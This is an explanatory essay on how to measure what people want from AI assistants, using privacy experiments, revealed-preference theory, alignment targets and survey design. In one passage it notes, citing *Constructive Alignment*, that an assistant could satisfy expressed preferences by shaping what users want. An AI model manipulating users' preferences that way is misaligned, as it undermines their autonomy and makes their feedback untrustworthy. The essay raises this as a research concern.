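Cofone tested this on 357 people in the United States. They answered a short online survey about coffee and could then choose a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if they let the researchers publish their name and favourite drink on a website. They could decide at once or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. All the vouchers arrived a week after that email, so waiting to decide didn't delay them.

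In a control group, the timing of the decision did not affect the value of either voucher. In a second group, waiting reduced both vouchers by $1. In a third, deciding at once reduced both by $1.

| Group | Postponed | Chose privacy at once | Gave up privacy at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 26 (21.8%) | 30 (25.2%) | 63 (52.9%) |
| Waiting cost $1 (118) | 17 (14.4%) | 24 (20.3%) | 77 (65.3%) |
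| Deciding at once cost $1 (120) | 73 (60.8%) | 12 (10.0%) | 35 (29.2%) |

Cofone treats postponing the choice as flexibility and choosing the private voucher early as commitment. Charging people to postpone reduced postponing by 34%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Charging for commitment significantly reduced early choices of the private voucher, by 60%, and the share who postponed nearly tripled. He concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment, and therefore that uncertainty drives their privacy choices more than temptation does.

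We can learn almost nothing about flexibility from the jump to 60.8%, because the instructions for this group stated that the vouchers would increase to $5 and $7 if people waited. Someone who was already certain of her choice could wait and get the same voucher at the same time, worth a dollar more. Most people in both groups chose the option that paid more, including 101 of 118 people when that option was deciding at once.

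The informative participants are those who gave up a dollar, which 17 of 118 did for flexibility and 12 of 120 did for commitment to privacy. Cofone describes this as people being about 44% more likely to pay for flexibility and admits that the numbers are small, but they are too small to support the conclusion. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 13, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 30% of the time if people valued the two equally. Comparing the 60% and 34% reductions doesn't help much, because that difference could easily be chance too (p is about 0.25).

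Neither explanation covers the 35 people who paid a dollar to decide at once and then gave up their privacy. They can't have been protecting themselves from the temptation to disclose. Presumably they wanted to get the decision over with or didn't read the options closely, and the same is probably true of some of the 12 who paid to decide at once and chose privacy. Altogether, when deciding at once cost a dollar, 39% of people paid it, while only 14% of the other group paid a dollar to wait. Cofone mentions the nuisance of coming back to the decision later, which on these figures may matter more than either of the motives he set out to separate.

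The design also made temptation hard to detect. People who waited for the email were still a week away from their voucher when they chose, so they had no immediate reward to resist. People who don't foresee their own weakness also won't pay for protection against it. Cofone says such people would just take the larger payment. Low demand for commitment therefore can't rule out temptation. The survey also didn't ask participants how much they cared about privacy, so the experiment has no measured gap between words and behaviour to explain.

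A better test would keep what people lose by waiting the same for everyone and tell only half of them that more information was coming. If uncertainty matters, that half should postpone more often. To test for temptation, the researchers could deliver some coffee vouchers as soon as people choose and others a week later, and see whether more people give up their privacy for an immediate voucher.

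#### Vague risks can make people more careful

Another difficulty with the uncertainty argument is that it works for a reward that might disappear, but a privacy harm is a loss that might occur. Not knowing the odds doesn't automatically make a loss smaller. If a leak would cost you 60 cents and you think the chance is somewhere between 10% and 50%, your best guess of the expected loss is about 18 cents, the same as if you knew the chance was 30%. To explain why people disclose, Cofone has to add that people give vague harms less weight than definite ones.

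The opposite happened in an experiment by Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), reported in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*. They offered 610 people a choice between a standard basket of products and one that an AI had personalised. The personalised basket was worth 30 cents more but required personal data, which might leak to a pricing algorithm and raise a later price by 60 cents. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. In a comparison group, people also handed over data, but a lottery rather than a leak decided whether the price went up.

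When people knew the odds, about half chose the personalised basket, whether they faced a leak or a lottery. When the odds were vague, 56% chose it if they faced a lottery, 42% if their preferences might leak, and 34% if their age, gender and income might leak. Vagueness about a leak seems to have made people share less. With about 100 people in each group, the drop from roughly 50% to 34% for age, gender and income is unlikely to be chance, but the drop to 42% for preferences could be.

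This doesn't prove Cofone wrong. Erlei and colleagues cite earlier studies that point the other way, including one in which people put a lower value on their data when they were unsure who would receive it. Their participants also read an explicit warning about leaks just before choosing. Apps don't normally show you a range of probabilities when you open them, and a risk you never think about may affect you differently from one you know is vague. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that uncertainty makes people more willing to disclose data.

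If people disclose mainly because they lack information, clear information should change their behaviour a lot. In a 2011 shopping experiment, people paid an average of $15.88 for a vibrator on websites with information about how well they protected privacy, and $15.26 on sites without it. Cofone cites this study as evidence that people choose protection when they can see it, while Solove cites it as evidence that informing them achieves little. The effect is real but small, at 62 cents, and the premium was about the same for batteries.

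### Resignation

Solove also suggests that information changes so little because people may believe that nothing they do will make much difference. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper developed this idea in a 2015 report on American consumers, arguing that many people who give up their data are resigned to losing control of it and don't regard the exchange as a fair deal.

Resignation can be rational. Solove quotes an estimate that reading every relevant privacy notice would take a person about 201 hours a year. Refusing one company's request is easy, but thousands of companies collect data, so a few refusals may barely reduce the risk. Solove, a privacy expert, says he used to opt out of mailed catalogues but gave up because they kept multiplying.

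A resigned user and an indifferent one look identical in a usage log, since both leave memory on. Offering them a control that obviously works should distinguish them, because only the resigned user would use it. But a resigned user may not believe the control works, in which case she won't use it. A study therefore has to ask people what they think would happen if they switched memory off, as well as whether they would like to.

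Resignation explains people's behaviour better in everyday life than in the laboratory. The worried shoppers in Berlin could have refused any of the animated assistant's questions with a click, but they still answered most of them. Few companies can have already known some of the answers, such as how photogenic the shoppers considered themselves, though the shoppers may have thought that companies knew everything.

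In the second round of an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people whose data had leaked in the first round had about six times the odds of choosing the personalised basket. The researchers suggest that these people may have got used to leaks or given up. However, only people who had chosen the personalised basket could suffer a leak, and the reported regression doesn't adjust for this. The result may mostly show that people who liked personalisation in the first round still liked it in the second. The right comparison is among people who chose the personalised basket in the first round, because chance alone determined which of them had their data leaked.

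### People misjudge what will influence them

Even someone who answers carefully about the exact choice she will face may be wrong about what she will do. In a summary of their 2018 paper *Beyond the Privacy Paradox* for LSE Business Review, Adjerid, Peer and Acquisti describe experiments that separated people's actual privacy protection from how protected they felt.

Participants took two surveys that collected personal information. In the first, researchers told some participants that they had weak protection, with their answers linked to their email address, sent unencrypted and shared with outside parties. Others had strong protection, with no link to their email address, encryption and no sharing. In the second survey, everyone had the same middling protection, with no link to their email address but no encryption. This was an improvement for people who had started with weak protection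 and a loss for those who had started with strong protection. Any difference between the two groups in the second survey had to come from the comparison with the first.

Both the actual level of protection and the change from before could affect what people disclosed. But people overestimated how much the actual level would affect their choices and underestimated how much the change would. Adjerid and colleagues think this accounts for part of the privacy paradox, because people are too confident that objective facts drive what they do. Their explanation fits the gift-card experiment, in which the card that women happened to start with had a large effect.

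This gives developers a reason to distrust answers to questions like "Would you share more if we encrypted your conversations?" People will tend to say yes, but encryption will matter less than they said, and what they are used to will matter more. An assistant that switches from keeping everything for ever to keeping it for a year may win more trust than one that has always kept it for a year. The order in which a study shows different versions matters for the same reason, since people who see a very intrusive version first may find the next one reasonable.

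### People who say they don't care and protect themselves anyway

All these explanations concern people who claim to care more than their behaviour suggests, but people can also claim to care less. Colnago and colleagues asked 60 people how they protect their privacy and compiled a list of 77 behaviours, such as lowering one's voice or hiding one's online status. They then asked 255 other people about ten of these each, and on average people had done 7.7 of the ten at least once. Three days later, 73 of the 255 said how far they agreed with statements about privacy. Of these, 52 gave at least one dismissive answer that didn't match something they had done to protect their privacy.

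That figure rests on a very broad definition. A person counted if she disagreed with even one expression of worry among dozens of statements and had ever taken one step to protect her privacy. Only 1% of the sample agreed that privacy was not important to them. The share was 23% when the researchers counted only people who agreed that they were not particularly concerned and who had acted mainly for privacy. All the behaviour was self-reported.

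The most common reason people gave was that taking the precaution had reduced their worry. One participant didn't worry about people seeing her profile because she had already restricted who could see it. If worried people protect themselves and then stop worrying, they will appear in a survey as unworried but well protected, and any correlation between concern and behaviour will understate how much worry influences behaviour. A user who switched off an assistant's memory last year may now truthfully say that its memory doesn't concern her.

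People also distinguished between being worried and having a preference. In about two-thirds of the cases where participants had taken a precaution but denied the matching worry, they agreed that they wanted the protection. One participant who avoided online spying without worrying about it called this "a stand based on my values, not my concerns". Many privacy surveys measure only concern, so they would record this person as not minding.

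The same act can also have different motives. The researchers had collected the list by asking how people protect their privacy, but only 30% of the reasons people gave for these acts were mainly about privacy. One person used a second email address to keep things organised. Likewise, some users will turn off an assistant's memory because the assistant keeps bringing up an old recipe. A developer would be wrong to conclude that everyone who turns memory off is privacy-conscious, or that everyone who leaves it on is indifferent to privacy.

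### Telling the explanations apart

To tell these explanations apart, a study has to test something for which they predict different results. Usually this means randomly varying one feature of the question or the choice and keeping the rest the same. The table gives a test for each explanation and how a study of AI preferences should change if that explanation applies.

| Explanation | Sign that it applies | Test that separates it from rivals | Change to a study of what people want from AI |
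|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched questions | A specific question predicts the act much better than a general one | Ask the same people both, then record the act | Ask about the exact setting, type of data and period |
| Context | Answers and choices both change with who gets the data and why | Keep the data the same and vary the recipient or purpose | Name the recipient and purpose in every question |
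| Low perceived risk | People who disclose think harm is unlikely, but would mind it a lot | Keep the data and recipient the same and vary the stated chance of harm | Ask how likely and how bad the harm would be, and don't treat a price as the value of privacy |
| Cheap talk | Demand for privacy falls when the question mentions a cost | Vary whether the question mentions a cost, and whether people really pay it | State what people would lose, such as convenience or money |
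| Temptation | People regret disclosing and will pay to restrict themselves | Give some people the benefit at once and others later, and offer both a way to commit | Let people set rules in advance, and ask later whether they still endorse them |
| Uncertainty | People change or postpone their choice when they expect to learn more | Keep the price of waiting the same and promise information to half | Explain what happens to the data before asking, and allow "I don't know yet" |
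| Resignation | People want control but think protective steps are useless | Offer everyone the same easy control, and show half of them proof that it works | Ask whether people believe the setting does what it says |
| Misjudged influences | People expect one thing to sway them and respond to another | Have one random group predict its choices and another make them | Observe choices where possible, and vary which version people see first |

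## Deciding which preference to measure

A developer needs to decide which kind of preference it is trying to satisfy before it picks a method, because a survey and a usage log measure different things. It could find out exactly why users leave an assistant's memory on after telling a survey they want it off, and still not know which setting to ship. If the reason is temptation, for example, the developer has to choose between what users want in the moment and what they had planned, and an experiment can't settle that choice. It also shouldn't leave the choice until the results are in, because a company that benefits from stored data will probably find the 90% who left memory on more convincing than the 70% who wanted it off.

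### Two readings of the MIT data

Athey and colleagues found that MIT students mostly chose Bitcoin wallets without regard to their own privacy ratings. They point out that their results can support two opposite policies. If small rewards, small inconveniences and reassuring text pull people away from what they really want, then asking for consent isn't enough, and people need some protection from their own choices. But if survey answers mean little and behaviour is the better guide, privacy laws based on surveys would burden firms to satisfy preferences that people barely hold.

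The experiment doesn't show which of these readings is right. Nobody wants a wallet because it is at the top of the page, so the effect of the wallets' order may be evidence for the first reading. It could also come from students who hardly care which wallet they get, and for them taking the top one isn't a mistake. Showing students what their wallet reveals and letting them switch freely would help. Even then, the result would matter only to someone who had already decided that informed choices count for more than uninformed ones.

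Both readings depend on a distinction that *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) draws between revealed preferences and "normative preferences", which represent a person's actual interests. Economists usually assume that the two are the same. That is reasonable when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but less so when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares, because surveys show that workers on average wrongly think those shares are less risky than a diversified fund.

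### When choices are weak evidence

Beshears and colleagues list five circumstances in which people's choices are likely to differ from their interests, and illustrate them mostly with savings. One is passive choice. At four companies, 25% to 43% of employees were in the retirement plan six months after being hired if they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% if the company enrolled them automatically. Assuming that nobody joins or leaves just to defy the default, this difference of 50 to 67 percentage points means that at least half of the employees would have taken whichever default they got. Those employees' enrolment is therefore almost no evidence of what they wanted.

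Complexity is another circumstance. Participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds in a plan. When two firms let employees join by accepting one ready-made option, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, although the other options were still available. People also learn little from experiences they haven't had themselves. After employees of Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing lost the retirement savings they had invested in company shares, workers elsewhere did little to reduce their own holdings. Marketing matters too, since some investors pay about ten times as much as others for funds that track the same index. The last circumstance is a delay between a choice's benefits and its drawbacks, which leads to the temptation problem.

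Usage logs are probably weak evidence of whether an assistant's memory feature serves users' interests. The company sets the default, the controls may be hard to understand, few users have suffered a leak, advertisements stress convenience, and any harm comes later. Users may still be right to leave the feature on, just as many employees are presumably glad that they were automatically enrolled in a retirement plan.

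Beshears and colleagues suggest combining several methods to get closer to people's interests. Researchers can model people's mistakes explicitly, make people choose without a default, combine the choices of many people, ask people what they want, look at informed preferences, or give more weight to choices people make after long experience. They add that self-reports should have "some standing" because these reports reveal something about a person's goals and values (quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Revealed preferences*, 2008).

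None of these methods is reliable by itself. Averaging over many users removes random errors, but not an error that a default setting causes in most users. Experience is also a less reliable guide when the product changes what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction with AI systems. After a year with an assistant that remembers everything, a user may want to leave its memory on because she has learned how useful it is, or because she no longer keeps her own notes. Her choice is better informed in the first case, but in the second the developer is measuring a preference it helped create.

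### Behaviour fits opposite goals

Economists were arguing about how to infer preferences from choices long before anyone used such inferences to train an AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen, 1973) for the point that reliable inferences from behaviour may require controversial assumptions about human rationality. According to Hédoin's *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian critique’*, some defenders of revealed preference theory have replied that Sen's arguments do not weaken its modern version.

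One way to defend revealed preference theory is to claim less for it. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that older models derived choices from preferences, while revealed preference theory starts from choices and treats a preference ordering as a formal description of them. Such a description doesn't cover people's motives, so it can't be wrong about them. But then "users prefer memory on" means only that users leave memory on, and the developer has learned nothing about whether leaving it on is good for them.

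Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's behaviour alone is not enough to infer her goals. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores her options according to her goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and tries to infer R.

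Suppose a user can leave memory on or turn it off, and R scores how much she wants each option, with 1 for on and 0 for off. If she always picks the option with the highest score, she leaves memory on. Now suppose a second user has the opposite goals, so that on scores −1 and off scores 0, but she always picks the option with the lowest score. She also leaves memory on. Their logs are identical, even though only the first user wants memory.

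The same thing happens with any number of options, because whatever has the highest score under R has the lowest under −R. More data don't help, because the problem remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Any goals are compatible with any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. For example, the user might have no goals and simply leave every setting alone.

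Choosing the simplest explanation can't separate a sensible account of a person from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner, and reversing both adds almost nothing to the program. The account with no goals is among the shortest of all. A realistic account is longer, because it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number sways people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the realistic account is longer, but they don't prove it. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, while the reversal itself is just algebra.

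Users are unlikely to always pick what they like least, but the same choice can realistically fit opposite preferences, depending on what the user believes. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a poker hand that only one unlikely combination of cards can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, but Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. Calling is sensible in both cases. Similarly, a user who never touches the memory setting may want the assistant to remember her and think memory is on, or want it to forget her and think memory is off.

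Asking people what they want also requires assumptions, because an answer is itself an action that has to be interpreted. Someone who ticks "off" for memory might be honest and want it off, or might be lying and want it on. A survey replaces the assumption that people choose competently with the assumption that they understand the question and answer it honestly, which is often a better assumption but can also be wrong.

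### Assumptions that make inference possible

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People rely on them whenever they judge each other's motives, usually without noticing.

AI researchers most commonly assume that people make random mistakes but tend to choose what is better for them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general version of the formula for pairwise comparisons. The probability of a choice is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the choice's expected value to the person and β is how reliably she chooses well. If a user turns memory on for nine conversations in ten, then β times the difference in value between on and off is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. If β is 1, memory on is worth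 2.2 more to her than memory off. If β is 0.5, it is worth 4.4 more, and if β is −1, it is worth 2.2 less. Her behaviour determines only the product of β and the difference in value, so the conclusion that she likes memory depends on assuming that β is positive.

This assumption fails when mistakes all go in one direction, as they do with defaults. A researcher can then assume a particular kind of mistake and measure how common it is. Imagine that a developer turns memory on by default for a random half of new users and off for the others. A month later, 90% of the first group and 30% of the second have it on. If some users keep any default and the rest choose what they want, the difference between the groups means that 60% of users keep the default. The 30% in the second group who have memory on must have chosen it, so three-quarters of the 40% who make a choice want memory on.

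So the developer has an estimate for the users who chose, but not for the 60% who would have kept either setting, and whose experience therefore depends on the default. The developer could ask them, or get them to choose after trying both settings, but it can't assume that they would split the same way as the users who changed the setting.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a broader assumption called resource rationality, which is that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. A researcher who accepts it will give more weight to a decision that someone thought about for a while than to a setting left unchanged in a menu she never opened. This seems a sensible way to treat evidence about settings. However, Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult in practice to explain human biases in general with such ideas.

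### Users and citizens

A developer who knew exactly what people want as users would still not always know what they want as citizens. Suppose everyone in a community of 100 people can use an AI assistant that saves time by skipping checks. Each person who uses it gains 3 units of benefit. But its errors end up in records that everyone relies on, so each person's use takes 0.05 units from every member of the community, including the user.

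Whatever the others do, a person who starts using the assistant gains 3 and loses 0.05 from her own use, so she is 2.95 better off. If all 100 people use it, however, each gains 3 and loses 100 × 0.05 = 5, which leaves everyone at −2, compared with 0 if nobody used it. The same person can use the assistant every day and vote to ban it without hypocrisy or confusion, because giving it up alone would leave her 2.95 worse off, while a ban would leave her 2 better off.

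A usage log can't show whether people would vote for a ban. If each person's use harmed everyone by 0.02 instead of 0.05, everyone would still use the assistant, but universal use would leave each person at +1 and they would all vote against a ban. The log would show 100% adoption in both cases. To tell them apart, the developer has to ask people about a rule for everyone or measure the harm directly.

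Citizens' votes can also fail to show how much a policy would harm a minority. Suppose the cost is again 0.05, but ten of the 100 people are disabled and gain 30 from the assistant instead of 3. With universal use, those ten are each at 25. The other 90 would still vote for a ban, which would gain them 180 in total, while the ten would lose 250 in total. A better question would include an exemption. If only the ten used the assistant, they would each be at 29.5 and everyone else at −0.5. A survey that offers only "ban" and "no ban" would miss this option.

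The best-known evidence on the difference between users and citizens comes from self-driving cars. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of US residents about cars that must choose whom to harm in an unavoidable accident. In one survey, 76% of 182 participants said it would be more moral for the car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, an average of 23% approved.

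Another survey asked people to imagine riding with a family member, or with someone else. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on average, but their median likelihood of buying a car that minimises casualties was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protects its passengers at all costs. In a further survey, participants divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. Programming a car to kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

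The results so far resemble the example with 100 people, but participants also opposed a law enforcing such sacrifices. Their average agreement with legal enforcement was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. The median likelihood of considering buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that a law requiring cars to minimise casualties could increase deaths overall by delaying a technology that prevents many accidents. They also note that these were early opinions on a new subject and might not last.

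Wanting other people's cars to sacrifice their passengers is different from wanting a law that also applies to your own car. A study of citizens' preferences should ask about the law, because questions about what is moral, or about other people's cars, let respondents leave themselves out. Nobody in the car study bought a car, so the conflict was entirely between things people said. Some apparent gaps between words and behaviour may also reflect two different preferences, such as a survey answer about how companies should treat everyone's data and one person's decision about her own assistant.

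### Six things an AI could aim for

Users' and citizens' preferences are not the only possible targets. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, describes six targets and finds problems with all of them.

| Target | The AI does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Literal obedience can be disastrous, as when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold |
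| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may be misinformed or mean harm, and my intentions don't cover every situation |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | My behaviour may harm me or others, or reflect poor options |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | Someone has to correct my actual preferences, and I might still want to do harm |
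| Interests | What is objectively best for me | My interests may conflict with other people's |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as I or my society define it | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Suppose a user who once told her assistant about a drinking problem now asks it to order wine. An assistant that follows instructions orders it. One that follows her intentions might check whether she wants cooking wine. One that follows revealed preferences might order it before she asks, because she buys wine every Friday. Her informed preference is what she would decide with a clear head, and it may be in her interests for the assistant to remind her of what she said about her drinking. An assistant guided by values has to weigh her health against her right to run her own life. A researcher who asks only "What do you want your assistant to do?" won't know which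 of these the respondent had in mind.

Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences apply especially to usage data. People choose things that harm them, because of addiction or because they don't know better. They also have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. People with few opportunities may adapt by wanting less, and an assistant trained on the behaviour of such users would treat their resignation as consent. Behaviour also provides little information about rare situations such as emergencies, where the assistant's response may matter most.

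*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough, although developers still rely heavily on preferences, including those they infer from clicks. Gabriel prefers to start from values, which can combine respect for a person's wishes with limits that protect other people, and thinks society needs a fair process for choosing them. But values are hard to measure without a clear definition. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition as too vague and proposes "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". A researcher can apply this definition by asking users to describe a time when someone handled a sensitive fact about them well, and what they were looking for in that person's behaviour.

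### The case against preferences, and the reply

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences, even informed ones, are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reasons, which we need to predict what someone would want in a new situation. A user who turned memory off to protect her privacy will probably not want to share her calendar either, while a user who turned it off because it kept bringing up old recipes might not mind.

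Sometimes a person has no ranking of the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good. A questionnaire that forces a choice will still record a preference. Preferences also change, sometimes because of the product. *Constructive Alignment* adds that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only goal, nobody can distinguish an assistant that respects its users from one that meets the goal by shaping what they want.

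Researchers also err when they collect one kind of preference and use it as if it were another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate preferences about one's own welfare from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social concerns. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories without thinking that a company should offer one.

Smart and colleagues found that 79% of the alignment papers they read never defined values, and that 87% used utility maximisation, treating alignment as getting the highest possible score. The second figure isn't surprising, because the sample consists of papers that cite a few well-known works, mostly on learning from human feedback, which maximises a score by design. The percentages also depend on readers' judgement. Readers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but only 51% of the time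 on whether it treated values as fixed, so the finding that 53% of papers did so means very little.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an assistant should meet standards that suit its role, and that everyone with a stake in it should negotiate those standards. They think raters already apply such standards, for example when they pick the more helpful of two replies.

Defenders of preferences can appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that every person and the AI satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, that people agree on the probabilities, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. The AI must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ. Critics reject the first assumption because real people's preferences have gaps and break the axioms. The theorem also leaves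 the weights open, and whether ten disabled people's need for an assistant outweighs a smaller benefit to 90 others depends on them.

I think a more persuasive defence is that anyone who sets aside people's preferences must replace them with someone else's judgement. The British Academy's lecture summary, *How market gives us what we want even if we are irrational*, accepts that preferences can be unstable but still defends a liberal view of markets and rejects the common inference that this instability justifies paternalism. AI developers should be especially wary of substituting their own judgement, because a company that decides what is good for its users may also profit from that decision.

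Some of the disagreement disappears when the task is narrow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learned preferences can work for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can easily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. Defenders can deal with many mistakes by using informed preferences instead of actual ones. And if the people affected are to agree on standards for a good assistant, someone has to ask them what they think. The critique is therefore a reason to change the questions rather than abandon them, and to stop treating users' clicks as conclusive evidence of what they want.

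### A rule for matching the question to the target

Before choosing a method, a researcher should write down the decision that the results will inform, who will live with the consequences, and what would make the decision a good one. She should then ask those people about the actual options, in the role in which the decision affects them. Studies of an assistant's memory, for example, will look quite different depending on the decision they inform.

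| Decision | Target | Whose views or behaviour | What to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much storage to buy | What users will do | Current users | How many leave memory on, with no claim that this is good for them |
| Whether memory starts on | What people would want if they understood it | Users, and people who avoid the product | Which starting setting they want after learning what it stores and trying both |
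| Which reply uses a remembered detail better | Quality by a stated standard | Raters who understand the standard | Which reply is more tactful towards this user |
| Whether to mention a past drinking problem when someone orders wine | The user's interests, within limits she sets | The user in advance, and people who know about addiction | What she would want the assistant to do if she asks later |
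| Whether assistants may store facts about users' friends | A rule for everyone | Users and non-users | Whether they would accept the rule for all assistants, including their own |

Some decisions require measuring more than one of these preferences. When an assistant stores facts about a user's friends, the friends bear part of the risk even though they never chose the product, so the developer should ask people what rule they would want for everyone. The developer will also want to know how many users would leave if the assistant stopped storing such facts. The researchers should agree before they see the data that this number measures what the company would lose by following the rule, and that it shouldn't count as a vote against it.

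## Asking people directly: surveys and interviews

Asking people what they want is usually the cheapest way to find out, but the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, 22% brought up worries about jobs and the economy. Anthropic (2026) also surveyed Americans at about the same time and found that 64% were worried about job loss. Most of that difference probably comes from how researchers asked, and less of it from who took part.

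### Whom to ask

In a probability sample, researchers select the people they invite at random. All five US surveys that Roser compared used probability samples. Quinnipiac's interviewers called randomly generated phone numbers, and the other four surveys used online panels that had recruited their members at random, mostly by writing to randomly selected addresses. In an opt-in panel, by contrast, people sign themselves up, often to earn small rewards.

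Opt-in polls can be badly wrong. Roser cites one from December 2023 in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel a month later, 3% agreed. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) links such errors to "bogus respondents", who click through a survey with minimal effort to collect the reward. In an earlier test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

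Bogus respondents distort survey results most when a view is rare. Suppose 10% of respondents answer a yes/no question at random. If 3% of the sincere respondents hold a view, the survey result will be 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 50% = 7.7%, more than twice the true figure. If half of them hold it, the result will still be 50%. An opt-in sample may therefore be good enough to find out whether most people want an assistant's memory off by default, but it can't reliably show that 5% want the assistant to keep everything for ever.

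Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans from the online panel of the polling company YouGov. The panel is opt-in, according to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, and it also produced the 20% figure on the Holocaust. Anthropic reports a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, but this covers only chance variation. A larger sample from the same panel would repeat any error caused by who joins it. The figure for job loss is probably still close to correct, because the worry is common. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's probability sample, 58% expected AI to have a negative impact on employment and jobs.

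Online respondents can also get a chatbot to answer for them. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of participants on one popular research platform said they had used AI to help with open-ended questions. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on the platform Prolific with 712,930 studies they had completed, and found AI help in only 1%. These findings can both be right if many people use AI this way occasionally. The problem is small so far, but 55% of the affected submissions included AI-supplied answers about attitudes, preferences and other things only the respondent can know.

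### How to word the question

The surveys in Roser's comparison differed a lot in how far negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones. The table shows three of these surveys, all from 2026.

| Survey | What people judged | Negative | Neither | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Whether more use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% equally concerned and excited | 9% |
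| Quinnipiac, March | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives | 55% | 11% gave neither answer | 34% |
| Annenberg, June–July | AI's impact on the United States over ten years | 39% | 35% equally positive and negative, 8% not sure | 18% |

Among people who took a side, 85% were negative in Pew's survey, 68% in Annenberg's and 62% in Quinnipiac's. Pew and Annenberg offered a middle answer, but that can fully explain the difference only if people in the middle lean strongly positive. To match Quinnipiac's results, about 25 of the 37 percentage points in Pew's middle group would have to become positive and only 3 negative. The questions also cover different things. Someone who expects AI to save her time at work may well say it will do more good than harm without being excited about it.

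The surveys therefore support the claim that more Americans are negative than positive about AI, but not that most are negative, which is false on Annenberg's question. Americans might not even be more negative than positive when asked about particular products. In 2025 the polling company Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and Americans split almost evenly. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports a follow-up with 500 US adults, which concluded that respondents to such polls have different kinds of AI in mind. The study was small and published on a blog, but its explanation is plausible, since people could take "AI" to mean a spam filter or a robot army.

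Researchers can ask respondents what they have in mind when they think of AI. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a questionnaire from February, asks near the start what type of AI first comes to mind. Before a later question about smart thermostats, it explains that some use AI to learn a household's heating and cooling patterns. It also asks separately about AI's impact on society and on "you, personally", because people can expect these to differ. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) similarly asks whether a particular AI application should exist, and then whether the respondent would use it. This lets people answer both as citizens and as users.

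It also helps to mention what people would have to give up. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". That wording is more informative than asking about safety standards alone, although slower development is a vague drawback that few respondents would notice in their own lives. Going without an assistant's memory has a more concrete drawback, since users would have to repeat themselves.

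It is best not to ask people whether they agree with a statement, because respondents who are confused or have no opinion tend to agree. The statement "AI companies should protect users by keeping memory off" has this problem and also suggests that memory is dangerous. A better question would be: "Some AI assistants can remember what you tell them, such as your job or a health problem, and use it in later conversations. Without this, you may have to repeat yourself. When you start using an assistant, would you want its memory to be on until you turn it off, or off until you turn it on?" Half of the respondents, chosen at random, should see the two options in the opposite order.

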